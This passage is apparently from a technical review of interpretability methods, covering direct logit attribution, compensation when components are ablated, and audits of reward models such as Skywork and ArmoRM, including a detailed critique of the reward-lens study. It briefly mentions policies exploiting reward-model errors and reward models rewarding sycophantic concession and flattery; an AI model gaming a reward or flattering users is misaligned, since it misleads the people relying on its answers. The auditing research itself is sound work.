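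A straight line is more consistent with constant opposition than with a backup that switches on at some threshold. A component could still appear to switch on while following the same linear rule throughout. If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1, for example, the component has no effect in an ordinary run and an effect of 1 at the neutral midpoint. Changes in the normalisation scale explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, so later layers were responsible for nearly all of them.

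The ratio of 52 to 16 probably doesn't hold for components in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidates for promoting or suppressing words connected with truth and falsity. With so few values of $\lambda$, another smooth curve might also fit.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested whether compensation is only a reaction to unnatural activations. It compared removing a block from an image model with making random changes of the same size in the same place. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the change.

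### Compensation shrinks in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how compensation changes with model size. Their prompts described John giving something to Mary, and the score was the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Attention heads called retrieval heads attend to the correct name and raise its logit, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict.

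Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of the most important retrieval heads with zeros and divided the result into exact parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$H$ is the drop in the score, and $D$ is the direct contribution that the removed heads made. $R$ is the gain from the copy-suppression heads suppressing less, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP sublayers, and $N$ is the part due to the final normalisation. For example, removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of compensation, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression ($R$) and 0.51 from the other components ($B$).

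They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, which share the same training data, at the point where each had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compensation | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Drop in the score | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the small model, the removed contributions predicted a drop of half a logit, but the score rose slightly. In the large model, the predicted drop was about a third too large. Part of the reason for the difference is that the small model's copy-suppression heads initially cancelled more, so there was more suppression to lift. Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger models. At a slightly higher loss of about 0.8 logits, they offset about 80 per cent of the loss that remained after suppression weakened in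 Pythia-410M, and about 9 per cent in Pythia-12B.

These results suggest that contributions may predict the effects of ablations better in large models than the early work on small ones implied. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from one grammatical task and the Pythia models date from 2023, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed the trend in a second model family, OPT. They also found that compensation shrank with model size when, instead of removing only the retrieval heads, they reduced those heads' weights to 4-bit precision or switched off many attention heads at once.

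### Three sources of error in finding retrieval heads

Contributions that are unreliable individually can still help to find the right group of components. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) searched for heads that answer a question from the meaning of a passage instead of copying a word. For example, such a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki", the person the passage connects with the tower. They scored each head by the sum of its contributions to the answer's logit from the relevant passage, minus a length-adjusted sum of those from the rest of the text.

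Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads of Qwen3-8B reduced its performance on 800 such questions from 0.401 to 0.000 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Disabling 50 heads chosen by a standard attention-based method reduced it only to 0.292. Disabling random heads made little difference, as did disabling heads with equally large contributions from other parts of the text. A large contribution was therefore not enough to make a head important.

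Gema and colleagues list three things that a contribution leaves out, and say that a linear correction could fix two of them but not the other.

| Source of error | What the contribution misses | Could a linear correction fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final normalisation | The scale applied to the final stream | In principle |
| Later attention | Later heads that amplify or cancel the head's output | In principle |
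| Later MLP sublayers | Nonlinear functions that turn the output into support for the answer | No |

One attempted correction is the tuned lens. For each layer, it learns a matrix and a constant vector that predict the model's final output from the residual stream at that layer. Multiplying a head's output by this matrix before applying the score direction roughly accounts for what later layers usually do with such an output.

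A fixed matrix can capture only typical behaviour, even for the two sources it could in principle correct. The final scale changes from token to token. Later attention is linear in a head's output only if the attention weights stay the same, and the head's output can change those weights.

The correction helped little in practice. On Gemma-3-27B, most high-scoring heads were in layers 35 to 60 with or without it, and the correction added only two candidates from an early layer. The uncorrected scores were better at picking a small number of heads whose removal did the most damage, while the corrected scores were better for large groups.

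Activation patching lets later MLP sublayers respond, so it can detect effects that the tuned lens misses. Gema and colleagues applied it to one head at a time to rank the heads of two models. Only two of the top ten heads on Qwen3-8B, and three on Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by contribution. Later MLP sublayers and redundancy between heads may each explain some of this disagreement. The contributions evidently identified a group of heads that the model depends on, but didn't show which heads matter individually.

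Another approach is to trace each component's influence backwards through the later layers, as relevance propagation does. Chen and colleagues do this from a single forward pass, without gradients or a trained lens. They divide a component's contribution among the earlier components that determined its attention weights or neuron activations, and repeat this until they reach the input words. On 100 prompts like the one about Mary and John, the method ranked the correct name first 97 per cent of the time in GPT-2 Small. It also assigned credit along the main connections between heads that earlier experiments had established. But Chen and colleagues tested six variants of their rules for dividing credit, so the result again depends on a choice of rules that isn't determined by the model.

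### Is the residual stream linear?

Researchers often justify direct logit attribution by saying that the residual stream is linear. Hewitt disputes this in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, and asks what it is supposed to be linear in. The final vector is certainly the sum of all component outputs. But suppose someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream after component $q$. The final vector becomes

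$$h' = \sum_{j \le q} c_j + v + \sum_{j > q} c'_j,$$

where $c'_j$ is the new output of each later component. These outputs change in nonlinear ways, so $h'$ is generally not $h + v$, and the original sum doesn't help to predict it.

Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense. Its last vector is a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others. If being such a sum made a network interpretable, every network would be interpretable. Hewitt concludes that tools such as the logit lens have to be justified by experiments, not by the architecture.

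This argument is correct, but direct logit attribution doesn't need the assumption Hewitt rejects, that later layers would stay the same after an intervention. It takes their outputs from one completed run and measures how much each vector in the final sum adds to the score. This only requires the score to be linear in the final vector once the scale is fixed, and Hewitt accepts that a model's logits are linear in its last layer.

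In a network without residual connections, splitting the score by layer would give the last layer 100 per cent and every other layer nothing, which is true but uninformative. Residual connections let many components reach the output head directly, so the split is more informative, but we still can't use it to predict how the score would change if we intervened on a component.

### More than one residual stream

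The formula for contributions also assumes that the model keeps a single running sum. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examines hyper-connections, a newer design that replaces this sum with several parallel residual streams and uses learned matrices to mix them between layers. A component's vector can therefore shrink, grow or spread to other streams before it reaches the output.

If the mixing only multiplies whole streams by numbers and adds them, the change to the formula is small. Let $k_i$ be the total weight with which component $i$'s vector arrives at the output head. Its contribution becomes

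$$\frac{k_i \, (\tilde{w} \cdot c_i)}{s}.$$

If a vector's product with the score direction is 8 and the scale is 5, the vector would contribute 0.8 instead of 1.6 when only half of it arrives. Leaving out $k_i$ would make the reconstruction check fail.

The mixing weights depend on the input, so $k_i$, like $s$, is constant only for one completed run. Removing an early component could change all the later weights, another interaction that the contributions leave out. It was also unclear whether the parallel streams carry different information or mostly duplicate each other. *Ablate and Rescue* therefore removed and restored streams during the forward pass, instead of judging their importance from attribution scores alone.

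## What have layer contributions shown about reward models?

Nadaf's *reward-lens* (April 2026) appears to be the only study that has split the scores of trained reward models by layer and compared the result with interventions. It found that the last MLP sublayers contribute most to the reward, consistently across hundreds of preference pairs. It also reports that contributions fail to predict the effects of interventions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It covers three pairs per model, and on some of those pairs the procedure probably couldn't affect the last sublayers at all.

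### Two related models

Both of Nadaf's models have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, from Skywork AI, is an ordinary reward model with one score direction. Skywork AI trained this series on about 80,000 preference pairs using the Bradley-Terry loss, which did better than the alternatives it tried (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*).

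ArmoRM-Llama3-8B has a more complicated head. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took the layers of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and froze them. They then fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small extra network, the gate, reads the residual stream at the end of the prompt and gives each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the score is

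$$R(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x, y) - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x, y)\big],$$

where $r_k$ is a rating, $g_k(x)$ its weight and $\lambda_k$ the size of the verbosity correction. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The original model, with the same layers and a single output, scored 83.6.

The two models aren't independent, because ArmoRM labelled 73 per cent of the pairs in Skywork's training collection (59,539 of 81,973). For each of those prompts, ArmoRM had scored five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preferred and rejected answers. Skywork's model therefore learned in large part to imitate ArmoRM, possibly including its mistakes. Liu and colleagues noticed one likely mistake, which is that ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. Nadaf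 tested a later release of Skywork's model, v0.2, which presumably learned from much the same data. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence about reward models in general.

### Preferences appear in the last layers

Nadaf used about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For each pair, Nadaf multiplied the residual stream after every layer by the score direction and subtracted the result for the worse response from the result for the better one. Nadaf then recorded the depth at which this difference first reached half of its final value, on a scale from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

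| Pairs | Skywork, depth | Skywork, final difference | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork's model, half of the preference typically appears only around layer 29 of 32. In both Skywork's model and ArmoRM, the MLP sublayer in layer 31 (the last, counting from zero) was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories: helpfulness, safety and correctness. A component picked at random from the 65 would make the top ten on about 31 of 200 pairs. In Skywork's model, the MLP sublayer in layer 30 made the top ten nearly as often, on 195 to 197 pairs. ArmoRM's contributions were more spread out. On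 safety pairs, for example, the MLP sublayer in layer 12 was its second most frequent top-ten component, with 139 pairs.

These two results are largely the same finding. Nadaf's curve is the running total of the contributions, so if the last few MLP sublayers supply most of the difference, the curve must reach its halfway point late. Large contributions from late MLP sublayers aren't unique to reward models, since the last MLP sublayer of an ordinary language model also made a very large contribution in Rana's study of forbidden words.

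Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's lower and more variable depths to its 19 ratings and its gate. But Wang and colleagues froze the layers before training the new head, so the layers were not trained on the 19 ratings, and the ratings and gate could affect the depths only by changing the score direction. Running the same analysis on those layers with their original single output would test this explanation directly.

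ArmoRM's depths may also simply reflect the size of its final differences. Both fall in the same order, from safety (depth 0.78, final difference 0.10) down to correctness (0.64 and 0.02). Nadaf's measure records the first point where the curve crosses half its final difference, even if the curve falls back afterwards, so a small final difference is easy to reach halfway by accident. For example, a fluctuation of 0.02 in the early layers would cross the halfway point for a final difference of 0.02, but not for one of 0.10.

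Nadaf also compared the two models' curves on one pair each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. Two curves that stay low and climb near the end will correlate strongly regardless of why they climb. One of these models was also trained on the other's labels.

Nadaf also compared the ten largest contributors for each kind of pair. Any two kinds shared at least nine of the ten in Skywork's model and six to eight in ArmoRM. Nadaf calls these sets circuits and concludes that Skywork's model uses the same one for every kind of preference. But a list of large contributors isn't necessarily a circuit, and Nadaf's comparison with patching gives a reason to doubt that this one is.

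### Contributions compared with patching

For that comparison, Nadaf used the first response pair for each of helpfulness, correctness and safety. Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response, replaced one sublayer's output with its output on the rejected response, let the later layers recompute, and measured the change in reward, called the patching effect. Repeating this for all 64 sublayers took about 30 minutes per pair. Nadaf then calculated the rank correlation between the absolute values of the sublayers' contributions and those of their patching effects.

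| Pair | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM | p-value, Skywork | p-value, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 | 0.0002 | 0.024 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 | 0.598 | 0.556 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 | 0.042 | 0.325 |

The correlations average −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Nadaf makes small errors in describing them. In the paper, Nadaf counts three negative correlations and two significant ones, but the table shows four negative and three significant. On the library's download page, Nadaf writes that the correlations were "never positive", although two were.

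Each p-value is calculated from the 64 sublayers of a single pair, so a small p-value suggests that the two rankings are related on that pair but gives no information about other pairs. The results also depend on the kind of correlation. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation was +0.42 (p = 0.0005), while the rank correlation was +0.125. Nadaf attributes the gap to single extreme components. Because Nadaf compared absolute values, the experiment doesn't test whether the signs of the contributions were right.

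The helpfulness pair on Skywork's model had the strongest disagreement.

| Rank | Largest contributions | Largest patching effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31: 5.60 | MLP, layer 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30: 1.90 | MLP, layer 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP, layer 29: 0.91 | Attention, layer 0: 6.09 |

The late MLP sublayers had patching effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention sublayers in the middle of the network (layers 11, 9 and 14, with effects of 13 to 16), so the ranking by patching also differed between pairs.

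The effect of 30.31 is suspiciously large, almost five times the average reward difference of 6.4 between the two responses in helpfulness pairs. If the patch had only given the model the rejected response's information, the reward should have moved roughly to that response's level. But at each position in the response, the stream still contains the embedding of the original word, while the first MLP sublayer's output comes from the word at the same position in the other response. Later layers then process a mixture of two unrelated texts. The 30.31 probably reflects the damage from this mixture more than the sublayer's role in the preference.

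### Can parallel paths explain the last MLP sublayer?

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. In this explanation, one can replace a late MLP sublayer's output because parallel paths compensate, while nothing downstream can make up for damage to an early layer. McGrath and colleagues showed that this kind of compensation occurs in language models. But it needs later components that can respond, and the MLP sublayer in layer 31 is followed only by the final normalisation and the output head, which can't.

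The normalisation seems unlikely to compensate for swapping the last MLP sublayer's output. If the contribution of 5.60 is correct and the preferred response has a reward of 10, with no bias, the swap would reduce the reward to 4.4 at the old scale. The scale would have to fall by 56 per cent to restore the original reward, or by 19 per cent if that reward were 30. Such a large change seems unlikely when the replacement vector comes from the same sublayer on a similar text. Nadaf's formula for the patching effect multiplies the score direction by the unnormalised final vector. If the code does the same, the scale can't compensate at all.

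Nadaf found that contributions and total effects disagreed most in the late layers. Redundancy is also an odd explanation for this, since McGrath and colleagues found that the two agreed best in the late layers of their model.

A better explanation is how Nadaf handled responses of different lengths. The head reads the reward at the last token. The two responses usually have different numbers of tokens, and the library copies activations only for the positions that both sequences have. If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, the last 100 positions keep their original activations, including the last token. The last MLP sublayer processes each position separately, and no later attention sublayer can carry a change from position 200 to position 300. Patching the last MLP sublayer must then have exactly zero effect on the reward, however much that sublayer contributes.

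This would also produce a trend across the whole network. A change at earlier positions can reach the last token only through later attention sublayers. There are 31 of these after the MLP sublayer in layer 0, one after the MLP sublayer in layer 30, and none after the MLP sublayer in layer 31. Patching effects should therefore shrink towards the end of the network, where contributions are largest. This could produce a negative rank correlation even without redundancy.

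If the preferred response is shorter, the procedure does replace the activation at its last token, but with one from the middle of the rejected response, before the model has processed the rest. The last tokens line up only when both responses have the same length. The documentation for *transformer_lens.patching*, the patching tools in another library, TransformerLens, says it "helps a lot" if both inputs have the same number of tokens. Nadaf argues that copying the shared positions is right for pairs with the same prompt. But patching the prompt changes nothing, because a model that processes text from left to right has identical activations there in both runs.

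All this is an inference from Nadaf's description of the procedure, and Nadaf doesn't report response lengths. Checking the released code would quickly confirm or refute it. If the inference is correct, patching either the last MLP sublayer or the attention sublayer in layer 31 should give exactly zero on any pair with a longer preferred response.

Even with equal lengths, the comparison would mix two quantities, because Nadaf's contributions cover only the last token, while the patching effects are total effects of changes at every response token. If both responses end with the same closing marker, as they normally do in chat formats, the first MLP sublayer receives nearly the same input at that position in both runs. Its contributions to the two rewards then nearly cancel, even though later layers depend on its output at the other positions. TransformerLens's documentation similarly explains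 that patching can find important parts anywhere in a model, while direct logit attribution finds them only near the end.

A fairer experiment would swap only the outputs at the last token, and only in the final sum. The last MLP sublayer would be a useful place to start, since no later component has to be held fixed. At Nadaf's speed of 64 sublayers in 30 minutes per pair, testing this one sublayer on all 200 helpfulness pairs would take about an hour and a half.

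Nadaf suggests that the disagreement is greater in reward models than in language models, because a single output allows more redundancy, and expects it to grow in larger reward models. The study includes no language model for comparison. The best evidence on size suggests the opposite trend, since Gupta and colleagues found less compensation in larger language models, though on one narrow task.

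### Do the contributions add up to the reward?

Nadaf writes that the contributions and the bias should add up to the model's reward "to floating-point precision", and that the library's tests check this. This conflicts with Nadaf's statement that the library multiplies each sublayer's output directly by the head's weight vector, without the final normalisation that both models apply before the head.

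In the earlier example with the final vector (1, 7), leaving out the normalisation gave a total of 9 for a score of 1.8, a gap too large to be rounding error. Perhaps the code treats the last layer differently from the paper's description, or the test compares the sum with the unnormalised product instead of the model's output, in which case it would check only the program's addition. The ratio between the summed contributions and the actual rewards would show which explanation is right, but Nadaf does not report it.

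Leaving out the scale doesn't change how contributions rank within a single response, but leaving out the learned gains can change both their ranking and their signs. For example, if the score direction is (2, 1), a component that adds (1, −1) has a product of 2 − 1 = 1 with it. If the gains are 0.5 and 2, the correct product is 1 − 2 = −1. If the library computes patching effects from the real reward but leaves the scale out of its contributions, then 5.60 and 30.31 are in different units.

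The depth at which half of the preference appears is also in doubt. Nadaf says that these depths hardly depend on whether one applies the normalisation at every layer, but gives no figures. Nadaf also argues that the different scales of intermediate readings don't matter because the study never compares magnitudes across layers, but finding the layer where a difference reaches half its final value requires such a comparison. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so applying the normalisation at every layer would enlarge the early readings relative to the last one and could move the halfway point to an earlier layer.

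### ArmoRM has a different score direction for every prompt

For ArmoRM, Nadaf used the average of the 19 rating directions. Nadaf calls this an approximation and explains that, because the gate's weights depend on the prompt, no single direction could be right for all prompts. This is true, but a preference pair has only one prompt. The gate reads the prompt before the response begins, so both responses get the same weights. For that pair, ArmoRM has an exact score direction:

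$$w(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(w_k - \lambda_k\, w_{\text{verbosity}}\big),$$

where $w_k$ is the direction for rating $k$. Researchers can read the weights from a normal run of the model and then use the standard formula. The resulting contributions would add up to the difference in ArmoRM's actual score, as long as each response keeps its own normalisation scale.

Averaging the ratings can give a component's contribution the wrong sign. Suppose the only two ratings are helpfulness and safety, and a component adds 0.4 to the preferred response's lead in helpfulness but subtracts 0.2 from its lead in safety. The average is +0.1. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1 on a mathematics prompt, the component contributes 0.36 − 0.02 = +0.34. If the weights are reversed on a dangerous request, it contributes 0.04 − 0.18 = −0.14.

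The average also leaves out the verbosity correction. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, the model's documentation, describes this correction as a transformation of the 19 ratings before the gate weights them. Averaging the uncorrected directions brings back the length bias that ArmoRM's design tries to remove. Nadaf is therefore comparing contributions to Skywork's real score with contributions to a number that ArmoRM never outputs.

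Nadaf's library can split each of the 19 ratings separately, which would avoid the averaging. This approach would still require evidence that the ratings measure what their names suggest. The LessWrong post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* examines this question for ArmoRM and concludes that a rating's name doesn't tell us whether anyone can audit it.

### Concept directions and tests for bias

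Nadaf also looked for directions in the residual stream that correspond to six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and confidence. For each concept, Nadaf took pairs of texts that differ in that concept, averaged the differences between their activations, and scaled the result to length 1. Nadaf then measured the cosine between this direction and the score direction. To test the concept direction's causal effect, Nadaf added it to the stream at several strengths and recorded how much the reward rose per unit.

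| Concept | Cosine, Skywork | Rise in reward per unit, Skywork | Rise divided by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The rewards rose along almost perfectly straight lines. The last column suggests this is because the library, by default, adds the direction after the last layer, where only the normalisation and the linear head remain. The rise in reward is then the cosine multiplied by a nearly constant factor, and the ratio of the rise to the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts. Any direction added there, even a random one, would give a nearly straight line. Nadaf instead takes the straight lines as a strong sign that the model represents these concepts as linear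 directions. Adding the direction at a middle layer would test that interpretation, because later layers could then respond to it.

In ArmoRM, the same ratio varies from 0.05 to 0.10. That would make sense if the cosines are computed with the average direction and the measured rewards are computed with the gate's weights.

The library also tests for biases by scoring two versions of the same answer, such as a short one and a padded one. Nadaf reports the results as Cohen's d, the average difference in reward divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

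| Version tested | Skywork | ArmoRM | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| More confident | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| More formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Flattering agreement | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

With two pairs, a huge value may only mean that the two differences happened to be similar. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs for each bias and doesn't treat these results as statistical evidence.

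They are still worth comparing with the concept directions, because the two methods disagree for Skywork's model. Longer and more confident answers received lower rewards, but adding the verbosity or confidence direction raised the reward. Flattering agreement also lowered the reward, but adding the agreement direction raised it more than adding any other direction. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards agreement on substance and penalizes flattery. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites, both raise the reward. The six directions may share something that the model rewards, such as fuller answers. This would fit Nadaf's finding that, in Skywork's model, the directions separating better from worse responses for the four kinds of pairs have cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with each other.

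### *Alignment Is Localized*

A different experiment seems at first to contradict the finding that preferences appear late. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 16 layers, with its instruction-tuned version and singled out layer 8. The data were 80 pairs of responses with human preference labels. For each pair, the outcome was the preference margin,

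$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this margin changed. A regression then tried to predict the change from 16 numbers: the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. The regression was a LASSO, which penalises every nonzero coefficient and so removes most predictors. Only layer 8 kept one, with a value of −0.18.

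Chaudhury's regression doesn't split a score into layer contributions, which would have to add up to the score for a single input. Each of its 16 coefficients describes how two quantities vary together across many inputs, and nothing requires the coefficients, or their products with the distances, to add up to any model's output. The distances are never negative and ignore direction, so a layer gets the same distance whether it moves the activations towards the preferred response or equally far away from it. The experiment also has no reward model, although Chaudhury calls the change in margin a "reward gain". The margin comes from the language model's own log probabilities, which are nonlinear in the final vector because of the softmax.

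The layer 8 coefficient is weak evidence for localisation. It is negative, so pairs on which the two models differed more at layer 8 had smaller gains. A LASSO also often keeps one of several strongly correlated predictors and drops the others, even if they carry almost the same information. Distances at neighbouring layers are probably correlated, because the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next. Refitting the regression on random subsets of the 80 pairs would show whether the LASSO still selects layer 8.

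Chaudhury's patching experiments are more direct evidence for the role of the middle layers. Patching only the four largest components of layer 9's activations had nearly the same effect as patching all of them (161.6 against 160.3). But the late layers' small effects are puzzling. If Chaudhury replaced the residual stream at every position, as the description suggests, then patching after the last layer gives the base model everything the tuned model has computed, and its margin should become almost the same as the tuned model's. A small effect there would mean that the two models' margins barely differ, and a large effect in the middle layers would then need an explanation other than a transfer of preferences.

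Nadaf's and Chaudhury's findings are compatible, because a tuned language model could differ from its base model mainly in the middle layers while the last layers contribute most of a reward model's final score.

### Other audits of reward models

No independent replication of Nadaf's results seems to have appeared by October 2026. Most other audits of reward models study how changes in the text affect the reward, without examining which layer is responsible. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite responses so that one attribute changes, such as sentiment or complexity, and estimates that attribute's causal effect on the reward. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looks for the tokens that reward models rate highest and lowest.

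Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another* (2026), measured biases in five strong reward models. Problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to remove them, and the researchers also found biases towards the styles of particular models and the order of answers. These results give more reason for caution than Nadaf's few probes, in which Skywork's model seemed to penalise length, confidence and flattery. Fein and colleagues also intervened inside the network, finding and removing directions in the reward model's internal representation that correlate with length. *One Bias After Another* presents this as a way to correct a bias without knowing its exact mathematical form. The correction also doesn't require knowing which layers produced the bias.

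Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes to go further and find the circuits that handle rare kinds of preferences, where training data are scarce and a policy might exploit errors. The proposal writes the reward as a weighted sum of circuit activations plus a remainder,

$$R(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, a_i(x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Any reward fits this formula, because the remainder $\epsilon(x)$ can include whatever the circuits leave out. The proposal is useful only if the remainder is small and the circuits keep their roles on new inputs. Liu reports no experiments, but suggests activation patching to confirm that the circuits matter. On preference pairs with responses of different lengths, patching would have the same problem as Nadaf's comparison.

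## Can a reward be split into recognisable features?

On one of Nadaf's helpfulness pairs, the last MLP sublayer of Skywork's model contributed 5.60 to the reward. An auditor, someone who checks a reward model before developers train other models with it, can't tell from that number what produced it. It might come from a correct answer, a polite tone or a bulleted list. It might also be the sum of 9 for correctness and -3.4 for length. To turn the contribution into a claim about what the model rewards, we have to split the sublayer's vector into parts that people can recognise.

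### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons are a poor choice of parts, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to learn better ones. Its encoder turns a vector $h$ into thousands of activations $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the few that remain:

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon.$$

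Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector, and the error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the decoder fails to rebuild. Training makes the error small while limiting how many features can be active at once. In the TopK version, which Nadaf's library includes, the encoder keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The autoencoder's features come without labels. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is active and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that a sparse decomposition doesn't by itself determine which feature represents which attribute. Its method therefore trains chosen features to follow attributes such as length, and uses lengthened and shortened rewrites to establish which direction means "longer".

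### The reward share of a feature

Suppose we train an autoencoder on the residual stream after the last layer, at the token where the head reads the reward. With a final RMSNorm and its scale fixed at the observed value, we can put the sum above into the formula for the score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \frac{f_i\,(\tilde{w} \cdot d_i)}{s} + \frac{\tilde{w} \cdot b_{\text{dec}}}{s} + \frac{\tilde{w} \cdot \varepsilon}{s} + b.$$

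The share of feature $i$ is its activation times $\tilde{w} \cdot d_i$, divided by the scale. Nadaf calls the dot product of the head's weight vector and $d_i$ the feature's reward alignment. Nadaf notes that it depends only on weights, so one can rank all features without running the model. But a feature with high alignment may rarely be active. Nadaf's version of the formula is approximate because it leaves out the error.

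In the earlier example, the final vector is (1, 7), the score direction is (2, 1), the scale is 5 and the score is 1.8. An autoencoder with two active features and no constant might split it like this:

| Part | Vector | Product with $w$ | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1: activation 6, direction (0, 1) | (0, 6) | 6 | 1.2 |
| Feature 2: activation 2, direction (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 4 | 0.8 |
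| Error | (−0.2, −0.6) | −1 | −0.2 |
| Total | (1, 7) | 9 | 1.8 |

The autoencoder's error should have its own row. Its squared length is 0.4, compared with 50 for the whole vector, so by the usual measure the autoencoder misses less than 1 per cent. Yet the error's contribution is 11 per cent of the score in size. The two percentages can differ this much because training penalises errors equally in all directions, but only the part along the score direction affects the reward.

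We can also train an autoencoder on the output of one sublayer. This would split the 5.60 itself, because the sublayer's output enters the final sum unchanged. For the stream at an earlier layer, the formula still gives the amount a feature adds directly to the final sum. Like any direct contribution, this amount omits everything that later layers compute from the feature.

Autoencoders seem to work worst near the end of the network, where the formula is most complete. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, took autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base model Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to reward models built from it. In layers 0 to 9, replacing the stream with its reconstruction changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. Beyond layer 9, the errors grew by orders of magnitude. Training autoencoders on the reward model itself should help, but an older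 experiment suggests that it may not be enough.

### Features of a preference model from 2024

In 2024, two researchers trained six sparse autoencoders on an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, based on the language model GPT-J. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features and covered the residual stream at one of layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. The layer 20 autoencoder had a very large squared error. One of the researchers wondered whether activations in the later layers of a reward model are sparse sums of features.

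The researchers ranked features by total effect. Removing all 32,000 features one at a time would have taken too long, so they first used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest difference in reward. They then removed each of the top 300 in turn and reran the rest of the network. They read the texts on which these features were active to form hypotheses, then tested them by writing new responses.

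| What the features marked | Test with edited responses | Result of removing the features |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | It scored lower than "Paris is the capital of France", although it was the intended answer | The reward rose, but part of the gap remained |
| Repeated text | Exact repeats of an earlier answer lost the most, paraphrases little | Most of the gap closed |
| Web addresses | Invented addresses scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris | Removing five features didn't close the gap |
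| "Thank you. No problem!" | Adding the phrase to a correct answer raised the reward | The gain disappeared for only some wordings |
| "You're right", "I stand corrected" | Conceding to the user raised the reward | The reward fell, but not all the way |

The features clearly affected the reward in the directions the researchers had predicted. But they left part of the reward difference unexplained in every row, and the study gives no overall figure for how much. Other features may have carried the same information. With repeated text, for example, a second feature marked the punctuation after the repetition. The edits may also have changed something else that the model rewards.

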